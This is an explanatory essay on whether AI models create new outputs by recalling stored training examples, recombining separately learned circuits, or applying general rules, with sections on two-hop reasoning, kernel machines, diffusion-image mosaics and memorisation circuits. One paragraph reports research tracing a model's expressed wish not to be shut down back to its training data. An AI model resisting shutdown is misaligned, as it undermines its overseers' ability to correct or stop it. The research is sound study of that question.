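# Recombined circuits or memorised examples: two explanations of new outputs from AI models

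## What has to be explained, and the terms needed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. After its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, it can answer questions, write programs and draft essays. Most of these outputs do not appear in the collection, and researchers disagree about how the model produces them. Some think it recalls stored examples and adapts them. Others think it combines pieces of internal machinery that it learned from separate examples, or that it has learned general rules. The same question applies to models that generate images.

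Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) illustrate the problem with a small experiment in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, on sentences linking invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Then they asked for the release year of Nadia's favourite language, and the model had to answer immediately, without writing out any working. Nadia does not exist, so no training document contained the question or put her name beside a year. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model was right about 20% of the time, clearly above chance.

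Although 20 per cent is a modest score, an explanation has to account for those correct answers. The year was in ordinary documents about Scala and the link to Nadia was in the new sentences, but nothing in training joined the two. Researchers call this a two-hop question because it requires joining two facts through an unnamed middle item, the bridge entity, which here is Scala. An explanation also has to account for why several models, including GPT-4o, fell to chance when Balesni and colleagues invented both facts and taught them in separate documents. The same models usually joined the facts if they could write out the steps.

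### How a language model computes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass.

The network's computation depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers that start out more or less random. In training, the model predicts each next token in a passage. A calculation then finds, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would have made the right token more likely, and a gradient step moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. Training repeats this a very large number of times. It doesn't store any example separately, because each passage only makes small changes to parameters that every other passage also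 changes. A "stored example" in a language model can therefore only mean an example whose effect on the parameters is distinct enough for the model to reproduce it.

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the layers add to that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the running total as a communication channel, the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in, so that after each layer

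new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

The two added terms name the two parts of a layer. Attention heads move information between positions by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position, and much of the recall of facts seems to happen in them.

Layers only add to the stream, so what one writes stays there until another cancels it, and layer 20 can read what layer 3 wrote. This makes recombination possible in principle, since two mechanisms that training built for different purposes can work together if the earlier one writes in a form the later one can read. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the failures with two invented facts come from a mismatch in form, because the model learned middle items like "Scala" as outputs of one lookup, and that form may not work as the input to the next.

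### Features, circuits and two ways to test them

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often study features instead of single neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable property, such as "Texas". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match, and this causal condition seems right.

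A circuit is a connected set of internal components that carries out one identifiable computation. The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Austin". In the paper's attribution graph, a map of which features led to which, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "Austin".

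A circuit fragment is a part of a circuit that does one step and can serve in more than one computation. The step from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin" would be a fragment if the model also used it to answer a question about Houston. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that circuits extracted for six tasks shared most of their components, when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers. Disabling one task's circuit hurt another task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. But an MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two computations can both use it without sharing a step.

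Two kinds of experiment test whether a proposed circuit is real:

- Ablation switches off an internal component to see what changes. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features (they pushed them below zero, which is harsher than switching them off), the model named other state capitals.
- A swap intervention replaces one feature with another to see whether the output follows. The same researchers suppressed "Texas", activated "California" features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and got "Sacramento".

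The swap is more informative than the ablation, which can show that a component matters without showing what it contributes. If the model had only stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair, we would not expect changing the state midway through the computation to produce the new state's capital.

### Memorisation, recall and retrieval

Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training passage word for word when given its opening. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) tested for this by giving a very small model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original. The model matched 4,047 of about 16 million passages exactly, or roughly one in 4,000. Much larger models can store far longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) extracted the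 whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly word for word.

Even an exact match with training text can have more than one cause. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) distinguishes recitation of passages that were repeated many times in training, reconstruction of passages that follow a predictable pattern, and recollection of the rest. A model that correctly continues "1, 2, 3, 4" matches many training documents, but this doesn't show that it copied one of them.

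Recalling a fact in new words is a weaker form of memorisation than reciting the text. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls it factual memorisation, where the output matches a training passage in content but not in wording. For example, a model might read "The creator of Scala is Martin Odersky" in training and later write that Odersky designed the language. Models very often recall facts this way from documents they cannot recite.

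In this debate, retrieval means producing an output by recalling one or more similar training examples, with or without small changes. A model might answer a word problem about trains by following a stored solution to another train problem and putting in the new numbers. It might also draw on several near-duplicates at once. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes work in which models patch together memories of partly overlapping passages. Retrieval differs from recalling a fact because it keeps the structure of the old example, whereas a recalled fact can appear in an answer that resembles no training passage.

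Everything a network does, including reciting memorised text, runs through some circuit. Lasy and colleagues, for example, found that circuits with at most 5% of the model's internal connections can start or sustain a recitation. The dispute is over whether a given circuit reproduces particular examples or does a step that is useful elsewhere.

### Three senses of "new"

In the weakest sense, an output is new if it is a new string, a sequence of tokens that does not appear in the training data. New strings are very easy to produce, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and a training set of ten trillion tokens can contain at most about 10^13 of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but most of the possible sensible paragraphs have never been written either. A new string could also be an old passage with the names changed.

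A new combination of known parts requires more. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden on "unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas". *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's categories into mathematics tests. In one, the training problems cover the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test problem combines these skills by asking for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Researchers call a pairing a held-out combination when they deliberately leave it out of training but train the model on each of its parts.

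The third and strongest sense is a new kind of structure, where the known parts and the known ways of joining them are not enough. In the matching *OMEGA* test, the model trains on counting words by listing cases, one letter at a time. The test problem requires counting everything and then subtracting the cases that don't qualify. Whether this structure is new depends on what else was in the model's training data, and subtraction arguments are common in textbooks on counting. In general, a structure can be called new in this sense only if we know that the training data did not contain it in any form.

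Sun and colleagues also have a category that fits none of the three senses neatly. A model trains on counting rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure. The new task doesn't require combining anything, and copying the old answer fails, but a general rule would cover it.

### One forward pass and a long chain of thought

A single forward pass allows a limited number of steps in sequence, because information travels up the layers and never back down. To answer the question about Nadia, the model must get from her name to Scala, then from Scala to a year. If "Scala" emerges at layer 20 and the release years are available only at layer 10, the second lookup comes too late, as Balesni and colleagues point out. But once the model writes "Scala", the word becomes part of the input to the next pass, and every layer is available again. Reasoning that a model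 writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought, and it spreads the work over many forward passes.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the limit as opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent operations that a network can perform between one readable token and the next. This depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with the length of the text. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 to 11,662 operations. These are elementary operations such as additions and multiplications, and a step of reasoning uses many of them.

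In practice, models can do only a few reasoning steps in one pass. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models began to answer two-hop questions in one pass only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Larger commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, without a chain of thought, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, and was close to chance on four-hop questions.

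A long proof or program may take many thousands of forward passes. Each pass could do something familiar while the whole sequence produces a structure that nobody has written before, so evidence about one pass does not carry over directly to a long output. Most circuit evidence is about one pass because, as Barez and colleagues note, most current methods explain the choice of a single token.

### The three answers, and why it matters which is right

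The first answer, stored examples, is that the model keeps recoverable traces of many training examples and produces an output by recalling those that resemble the prompt, with small changes where needed. In the Nadia example, the model would have to recall a passage about Scala's release and adapt it to a question about a person.

The second explanation is recombined circuits. Training on separate examples builds separate circuit fragments, and the model uses them together in combinations that no example contained. For Nadia, one fragment leads from her name to Scala, and a much older one leads from Scala to the year.

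The third is general rules. The model acquires a procedure that works for every input of the right form, including forms absent from training. For Nadia, that would be a way of following any known relation to any known fact. The failure with two invented facts is some evidence against this reading, at least for those models and that teaching method.

One model may do all three on different inputs, or on the same one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route from Dallas to Austin ran alongside a "shortcut" to the same answer. The mix also varies by task. *Beyond the Black Box* reports the strongest memorisation in factual questions, and more generalisation in translation and reasoning. The other two may even build on memorisation, as *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) argues from experiments in which models first memorised facts and then generalised from them.

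The answer affects forecasts of what models will be able to do. If models mostly retrieve, their abilities should stay close to what people have already written down. Recombination reaches much further, since a thousand fragments make about half a million pairs, and a general rule has no such limit within its domain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the mark of superintelligence may be what Boden calls transformative creativity, which means creating new conceptual spaces. We don't yet know which of the three mechanisms, if any, could produce this kind of creativity.

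The distinction also matters when interpreting an alarming output. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* discusses a response in which a model expressed a desire not to be shut down. The company's researchers looked for the training text that influenced it, using influence functions, which estimate how an output's probability would change if a training example were added or removed. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the response but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the passages dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs. An echoed phrase gives little indication of how a model will behave on other prompts, but a response that draws on a general theme gives more reason to expect similar behaviour, even where the wording is quite different.

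## The view that models draw on stored training examples

The best-known name for this view is "stochastic parrots". Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the problems with ever larger language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in training text that nobody has read through. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics about which forms go together and without reference to meaning.

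"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mainly argues that a model trained only on text has no access to what the writers wanted to communicate, so readers supply whatever sense they find in its output. The paper reports no experiments on what happens inside a model, and it leaves open the length of the sequences that it says models stitch together. If these are whole sentences, the claim is close to retrieval, but if they are two or three words long, the description fits almost any English text, even a very original one. A model could also recombine circuits, or follow a general rule for addition, without any grasp of meaning. Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" therefore implies much less about copying than people who repeat the phrase often assume.

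Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on automated planning, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that what looks like reasoning in language models is approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds something like the stored text one token at a time, so it can produce new text but may not reproduce the stored text exactly. He still recommends using models to suggest plans, which a separate program then checks.

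Some of his evidence comes from puzzles about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of them. When his group replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, it solved almost none, although the logic was the same and the change doesn't affect an ordinary planning program. We would expect this if the model was matching wording. In late 2024, however, the same group tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that writes a long chain of thought, and it solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half of the disguised ones. Familiar wording evidently still helped, but it can't explain the disguised puzzles the model solved.

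The size of the training data makes the view more plausible. A question that seems new to the person asking it may closely resemble examples somewhere in trillions of tokens of text. A model that found one of these examples and changed the details would appear to have reasoned.

### A trained network as a weighted sum of its examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gave the view a mathematical form. A kernel machine is an older type of learning program that keeps its training examples and compares every new input with them. Its output for a new input x is

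y(x) = Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b,

where the sum runs over the training examples x_i. K, the kernel, measures how similar the new input is to example i, a_i is the weight of that example, and b is a constant. Domingos proved that a network trained by gradient descent has approximately this form, however many layers it has. He concluded that its parameters are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and he questioned the common belief that deep networks discover new ways of representing their data.

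The proof follows the network's output on one new input x while training goes on:

1. If the gradient steps are infinitely small, every parameter w_j moves along a smooth path that lowers the total error L, with dw_j/dt = −∂L/∂w_j.
2. The output on x changes as the parameters move, even if x is not in the training data. Its rate of change is dy(x)/dt = Σ_j (∂y(x)/∂w_j)(dw_j/dt). Each term is the output's sensitivity to one parameter times the speed of that parameter.
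3. The total error is a sum over the training examples, so the movement of each parameter is a sum of separate pushes. Example i contributes −L′_i ∂y(x_i)/∂w_j, where L′_i is the rate at which the error on that example changes with the network's output for it.
4. Putting these pushes into the second step and grouping them by example gives dy(x)/dt = −Σ_i L′_i [∇y(x) · ∇y(x_i)]. Here ∇y(x) is the gradient at x, the list of the output's sensitivities to all the parameters. The product in brackets is large when x and x_i depend on the same parameters in the same way, and zero when they share none.
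5. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the final output. K(x, x_i) is the bracketed product added up along the path. The weight a_i is the average of −L′_i along the path, where moments of high similarity count for more, and b is the output before training began.

In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights are the same for every input. Here they depend on the input x, because the average in the last step gives more weight to the moments when example i was similar to x. In a remark, Domingos treats this as a small difference. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the dependence "difficult to interpret". Under the definition in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023), the result is not a kernel machine.

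Bell and colleagues also dropped the assumption of infinitely small steps, because they found that real training differs enough from the smooth path to matter. Their exact version is a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. This sum reduces to a single kernel machine with fixed weights if the derivative of the loss stays constant during training, which they argue is true of classifiers with the standard loss. Predicting the next token is formally a classification task, so this objection to Domingos may have an answer.

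A more serious difficulty is that the formula can count training examples as "similar" to a new input even when the network is applying a general rule. For example, suppose a network with a single parameter, y = wx, starts at w = 0 and is trained to minimise the squared error on two examples, input 1 with output 3 and input 2 with output 6. It ends with w = 3, so for an input of 1,000 it gives 3,000. The formula attributes 600 of this to the first example and 2,400 to the second. This division is correct, because the two examples raised w by 0.6 and 2.4 during training. But the network stored neither example. It learned to multiply by three, and it applies that rule even to an input hundreds of times larger than any in training.

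The formula also holds for a model that recombines circuits. Suppose the model answers the question about Nadia's favourite language using a circuit fragment that maps Scala to a year. Every document that trained this fragment involves some of the same parameters as the question, so K is large for those documents and they count as similar to the question, although none of them is about a person. Domingos points out that inputs far apart on the surface can be close by this measure, and gives the peaks of a sine wave as an example.

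The formula therefore correctly describes which examples influenced an output and by how much, but it can't separate the three explanations, because gradient descent produces the parameters in all of them. The stored-examples view depends on a narrower kind of similarity, such as shared wording or problem layout. There is some evidence that small networks are limited in this way. Courtois and colleagues trained networks on increasingly complex tasks, the last of which was to recover a shape from its boundary. The networks did perfectly on the simplest tasks but failed on the harder ones when a test input was too different from the training examples.

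Researchers can also design a language model to predict by similarity. In *Prototype Language Models*, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept the ordinary transformer layers and changed the last step. The model compares the final vector at each position with a bank of learned vectors, called prototypes, and keeps the few closest. Its scores for the next token are a weighted sum of the scores from these prototypes, plus a remainder that they do not capture. Training pulls each prototype towards the vectors of real tokens in the training text, so that it represents a neighbourhood of similar contexts. Models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters beat ordinary models of the same size in average accuracy or stayed within 2.5 percentage points of them.

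So a model can make its final choice by similarity to groups of training contexts and lose very little performance. But this comparison happens after all the transformer layers have run. A circuit that went from Dallas to Texas to Austin could finish before the comparison started, and the prototypes would only turn the circuit's result into a word.

### Pasting together pieces of old solutions

In a looser version of the view, a model can combine pieces of several stored examples instead of relying on a single similar one. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Faith and Fate* on three kinds of problem: multiplying numbers with several digits, solving logic puzzles where clues settle who lives in which house and with which pet, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers.

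Each kind of problem has a known procedure, so Dziri and colleagues could draw any solution as a graph that links each partial result to the results it came from. The graph for 7 × 49 starts with the digits, followed by 7 × 9 = 63, which leaves a 3 and carries a 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, then 28 + 6 = 34, and finally 343. For each partial result in a model's written working, they took the piece of the graph containing that result and everything that led to it, and counted how often that piece occurred in the training data. For multiplication and the list problem, the pieces behind correct answers had occurred significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of solutions from the training data and had not learned the procedure.

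Other results also suggested that models draw on stored examples. The researchers trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on worked solutions, and when they continued training for 420,000 steps, long after its accuracy had levelled off. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from their training, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one error in the working, so the models probably didn't get those answers from the working.

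Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pieces and success is only a correlation, because they could not look at the models' internal activity. Pieces that are common in training may also belong to easier problems. Recombined circuits would produce much the same correlation, since training only builds a circuit fragment if enough examples use it. To paste old solutions, a model must have seen whole pieces several steps long in training, whereas a model with separate fragments for multiplying digits and for carrying needs only to have practised each operation. The errors favour pasting, at least for those models, which mostly got single steps right but failed to join them into correct chains.

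These scores are out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero for larger numbers. Current models rarely get three-digit multiplication wrong when they can write out their working, and the best complete research-level proofs, which need much longer chains of correct steps.

*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that such chains would fail. If a model makes an independent error on 1% of steps, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. When each step builds on the last and the model sometimes recovers from an error by luck, its chance of being right after many steps can't stay above c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate per step and c is the chance of recovery. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was much smaller than ε, which makes failure almost certain. A model that checks its work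 and goes back to correct it has a much larger c. With ε at 1% and c at 9%, the ceiling is 90%. This is probably part of why the prediction didn't hold for models with long chains of thought.

Better scores don't refute the pasting explanation, because newer models have also trained on far more worked solutions and so have more pieces to paste. But the failures of 2023 can't support a claim about what transformers can do in general.

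### Image models as mosaics of training patches

The best worked-out case of pasting from training examples is in image generation. A diffusion model trains on pictures with random noise added and learns to estimate the clean picture. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, begin with a puzzle about this process. On a finite training set, the best possible estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training images. The weight of each image depends on how likely it is that adding noise to it would have given the present noisy picture:

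weight of image i ∝ exp(−(distance to image i)² / (2 × noise variance)),

where the distance allows for the fact that the noising process also shrinks the images. A small step towards the nearest image raises that image's weight, which makes the next step towards it larger. By the end one image has all the weight, and the output is an exact copy of it. A perfectly trained diffusion model would thus be a pure case of retrieval. Real ones produce pictures that are in no training set, so they must fall short of the ideal in some systematic way.

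Kamb and Ganguli found that two constraints are enough to produce new images. They studied convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across a picture. In such a network, the estimate for each pixel depends only on a window around it (locality), and the network treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs (equivariance). They worked out the best estimate that a network with these limits could make. It has the same form as before, except that the weights belong to patches of training images instead of whole images, and each pixel has its own set of weights.

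Distant pixels can therefore take their values from patches of different training images. With locality alone, a patch from the top left of a training image could only go to the top left of the new one, but equivariance allows it to go anywhere. When the process ends, every pixel has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings, so the finished image is a mosaic in which neighbouring pieces are consistent with each other.

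The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. An ideal model could return only one of those two images. The local version can produce any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour in the window around it, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The theory also predicts individual pictures. Kamb and Ganguli gave their equations and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results on four standard sets of small images, including handwritten digits, clothes and faces. The equations used only one thing from the trained network, the size of the window, which shrinks as the noise goes down. For networks without attention, the median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the theory accounts for, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network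 and the images. The equations also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

The fit is weaker for networks with attention, which can bring in information from anywhere in the picture. On one such network the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for equations that copy whole images. In most cases the network's picture resembled the predicted mosaic but contained a coherent object, as if attention had formed the object from the patches and smoothed the background. *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (Finn, Keller and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to include attention, and predicts that it makes distant parts of an image consistent with each other.

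Researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it more to the images, in which nearby pixels tend to be correlated, than to the architecture. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the 2025 paper found that unnoticeably small edits to the training images could change which pixels a network relied on.

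The survey also reports that a Wiener filter predicted the outputs of trained networks better than recent theories based on the ideal denoiser. A Wiener filter is the best noise remover that uses only averages and correlations between pixels. It contains no training patches, so a high r² by itself is weak evidence that a network looks patches up. The most accurate equations so far combine the patch theory with windows calculated from the correlations.

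Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, doubt that either locality or the statistics of the data is enough to explain new outputs. They trained several versions of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image in three stages, made new and fairly realistic faces. A version with four stages, which widened the window, mostly copied training photographs, and one with two stages made distorted faces. Reducing the number of internal channels left the window the same size but gave blurred faces. The same data can evidently lead to copies or to new images, depending on design details that the mosaic theory doesn't cover.

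A further test used images whose pixels can take only a few values, which makes them more like tokens. Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026) derived a matching formula in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*. In this formula, the weight of a training patch falls exponentially with the number of pixels where it differs from the noisy patch. With eight possible values and windows of three by three pixels, the formula and a trained network gave the same most probable value 92% of the time. With windows of seven by seven, this fell to 82%.

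There are about 134 million possible patches of the smaller size and about 10^44 of the larger, but the 5,000 training images contain at most about five million. With large windows, most noisy patches therefore have no close match in the training images. The network still produces an output for them, which may be why the formula for matching patches describes its output less well.

Bechara and colleagues also studied masked diffusion, where some pixels are hidden and the rest are clean. The ideal solution here is to look up the training patches that match every visible pixel exactly and use their centres. Trained networks did not do this, even when an exact match existed. With five-by-five windows and eight possible pixel values, the distance between the lookup's probabilities and the network's was 4.2 on a standard scale where zero means identical. A softer formula, which also counted patches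 that were only similar, had a distance of 0.11, although the researchers had fitted its softness to the network.

The stored-examples view has a detailed and fairly accurate theory for simple convolutional image models, whose outputs it describes as new arrangements of patches from training images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the theory from general constraints and did not examine how their networks store the patches. It also doesn't carry over easily to language models, because an attention head can read from any earlier position in the text and so lacks the narrow window that forces an image model to build mosaics.

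### The circuits behind word-for-word recitation

Nobody disputes that language models store some passages whole, and researchers have studied the mechanisms involved. Lasy and colleagues took Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo-125M could reproduce exactly, and shortened each opening until the model no longer reproduced the rest. This identified the point at which one more token determined whether the model recited the passage.

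They then looked for two circuits, one that starts a recitation and one that keeps it going. To find the first, they compared openings that stopped just short of the trigger with similar, unmemorised openings that led to the same next token. To find the second, they compared the same opening followed by either the memorised token or the one the model preferred. After "is a Polish weightlifter", for example, the memorised token was a full stop and the preferred one was "who". The circuit for starting used 141 of the model's internal connections (0.43%), while the circuit for continuing needed only 14.

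The circuit that starts a recitation also controlled whether it continued. When the researchers disrupted this circuit in the middle of a recitation, the model produced the memorised token in about 12% of cases, down from 97%. The circuits for continuing a recitation were poor at starting one. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger determines whether the model recites, while the text itself is spread widely through the network. This would explain why earlier researchers found memorised passages hard to damage.

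They also tested the circuits from Wikipedia on computer code, company emails and general web pages. Disrupting the 14-connection circuit stopped recitation in all three, and for code the memorised token came out 10% of the time instead of 78%. Restoring the circuit was much less effective at bringing recitation back. On code it raised the figure only from 10% to 13%. For web pages the paper gives two different results, 8% and 24%, both far below the 90% of an undisturbed recitation.

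This does not show that all memorised text has a common off switch. Almost any complicated process is easier to break than to start, and Lasy and colleagues think the disruption may just promote other tokens. Their circuits also stopped working when they switched components off by other standard methods, so the results depend on the carefully matched pairs of prompts. Many of the passages are formulaic sentences about minor athletes, so the model may have rebuilt some of them from the pattern without storing each one.

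Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, used larger models, with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, and a coarser method. They changed the attention in one layer at a time so that each token could attend only to itself. In the early layers, this damaged both word-for-word recitation and performance on general tests of reasoning and language. In many of the later layers, it sharply reduced recitation but left the test scores largely the same.

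Interfering with recitation did not hurt the general scores, as it should have if a model did all its work by reciting stored text. Exact recitation is therefore at least partly separate from the rest of what these models do. This is only weak evidence against approximate retrieval, because one wrong token spoils an exact match, and a model that can no longer recite a passage may still be able to use its content or copy its structure.

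### What the view predicts

If any shared parameters count as similarity, the view is compatible with every possible result. A narrower version, in which a model recalls examples that resemble the prompt and adapts them, makes predictions that could turn out false.

If models draw on stored training examples, their accuracy should depend on how close a problem is to something in the training data, even among problems that need exactly the same steps. Renaming the blocks in a puzzle should lower accuracy, as it did for GPT-4, and so should using unusual numbers in a sum. Equal accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar versions would be evidence against the view, provided that someone has searched the training data and found no close match for the unfamiliar version.

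If a model adapts old solutions, it should also sometimes make errors by adapting them too little. For example, when given a well-known riddle with one detail changed so that the answer is different, it should tend to give the original answer.

If this view is right, tracing an output back to the training data should show that a few examples account for most of the influence and that these resemble the prompt. Retraining the model without them should spoil the output. Researchers can check whether the tracing methods work at all by testing them on famous quotations, which have a known source.

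If this view is right, we would expect the model to contain paths that lead from a whole familiar prompt to its answer, with few intermediate steps that also serve other prompts. The swap that changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" is some evidence against this, though a model could still answer many two-hop questions from memory if the starting point and the answer had appeared together in training.

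The view's riskiest prediction concerns held-out combinations, where a model has trained on each part of a problem but on nothing that resembles the whole. The view predicts that the model will usually fail on these problems and that extra practice on the separate parts will help very little. Adding a few examples of similar combinations to the training data should help much more.

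## The view that models recombine circuits learned separately

On this view, models should often succeed at held-out combinations, because training builds separate circuit fragments that can run together in ways the training data never called for. Suppose that many training documents place the city of Lubbock in Texas and many others name the bluebonnet as the state flower of Texas, but none mentions both Lubbock and the bluebonnet. The argument that a model could still name the flower of Lubbock's state goes like this:

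1. Training on some examples builds a fragment A. Here, documents about Lubbock build a step from "Lubbock" to "Texas".
2. Training on other examples builds a fragment B, in this case a step from "Texas" and "state flower" to "bluebonnet".
3. Both fragments read from and write to the same channel, the residual stream.
4. An input can call for both fragments, one after the other, even if no training example did.
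5. So the model can produce an output that no training example contained.

The third premise is true of every transformer, and few people would deny the first two for simple facts like these. But a shared channel alone isn't enough to support the conclusion. B must also be able to read what A writes, A must be in an earlier layer than B, and something must select these two fragments from the many others in the network.

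### What two fragments need in order to work together

*When Skills Fail to Compose*, a paper from November 2026, shows how badly models can do at combining two skills that were learned separately. The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only soft prompts, which are short blocks of artificial token vectors placed in front of the input. Each block taught one skill, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end (26647378 becomes 66473782) or swapping neighbouring digits (66473782 becomes 66747328). When the researchers put two blocks in front of the number and the model could not write down the intermediate result, average accuracy was at most 7.6% on every model. When they ran the model once for each skill and passed the written result of the first run to the second, accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

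The skills could learn to work together, but mostly with particular partners. On two small models from the Qwen family, the researchers retrained each skill next to fixed partner blocks, and median accuracy on these pairs rose to 98.0% and 95.3%. They then replaced the partners with blocks that other training runs had produced for the same operations. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate alone, yet the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. We would expect this if two blocks can do the same job but represent their results in different forms, although the researchers looked for an internal cause and found none. Soft prompts are also a harsh test, because ordinary training adjusts the whole network at once, which gives its fragments many more chances to develop a common form.

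A forward pass never returns to earlier layers, so if the model finishes the step to "Texas" too late, it needs a second copy of the facts about Texas in later layers. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose found signs of such copies in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025). They trained small transformers on questions about invented people, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", and estimated from the models' predictions how much information each one had stored. The estimates fit best with models storing every relationship twice, once for the first step and once for the second. Models that wrote out the middle person (here, Bob's mother) seemed to need only one copy. The evidence for the second copy is indirect, because the researchers could not reliably read the middle person from the models' internal activity.

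*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) distinguishes skills from routing mechanisms, which determine how a model selects and reuses intermediate results. A model that has learned both steps of a problem could still fail because it has not learned the routing.

A chain of thought avoids the problem of layer order, as in the Scala example. It also puts the intermediate result in a form the model's circuits can use, because they were trained extensively on the written word "Texas". The model still has to pick the right next step.

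### When separate parts are cheaper than a list of answers

One possible reason training would build separate fragments, rather than store a direct link from Lubbock to the bluebonnet, is that the fragments take up less room. Suppose a model has to answer questions about the states that 50 cities are in, and the cities are spread across 10 states with r facts about each. A direct table from cities to facts needs 50r entries. Two linked tables need 50 entries from cities to states and 10r from states to facts, or 50 + 10r in total.

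| Facts about each state (r) | Direct table | Two linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 |
| 8 | 400 | 130 |

For n cities in m states, with r facts per state, the linked tables are smaller than the shortcut when r is greater than n/(n − m). That threshold is 1.25 here, so the linked tables are smaller once there are two or more facts per state. If every city had a state to itself, the linked tables would never be smaller. Training should therefore favour parts where many questions share a step, and shortcuts where a step has only one use.

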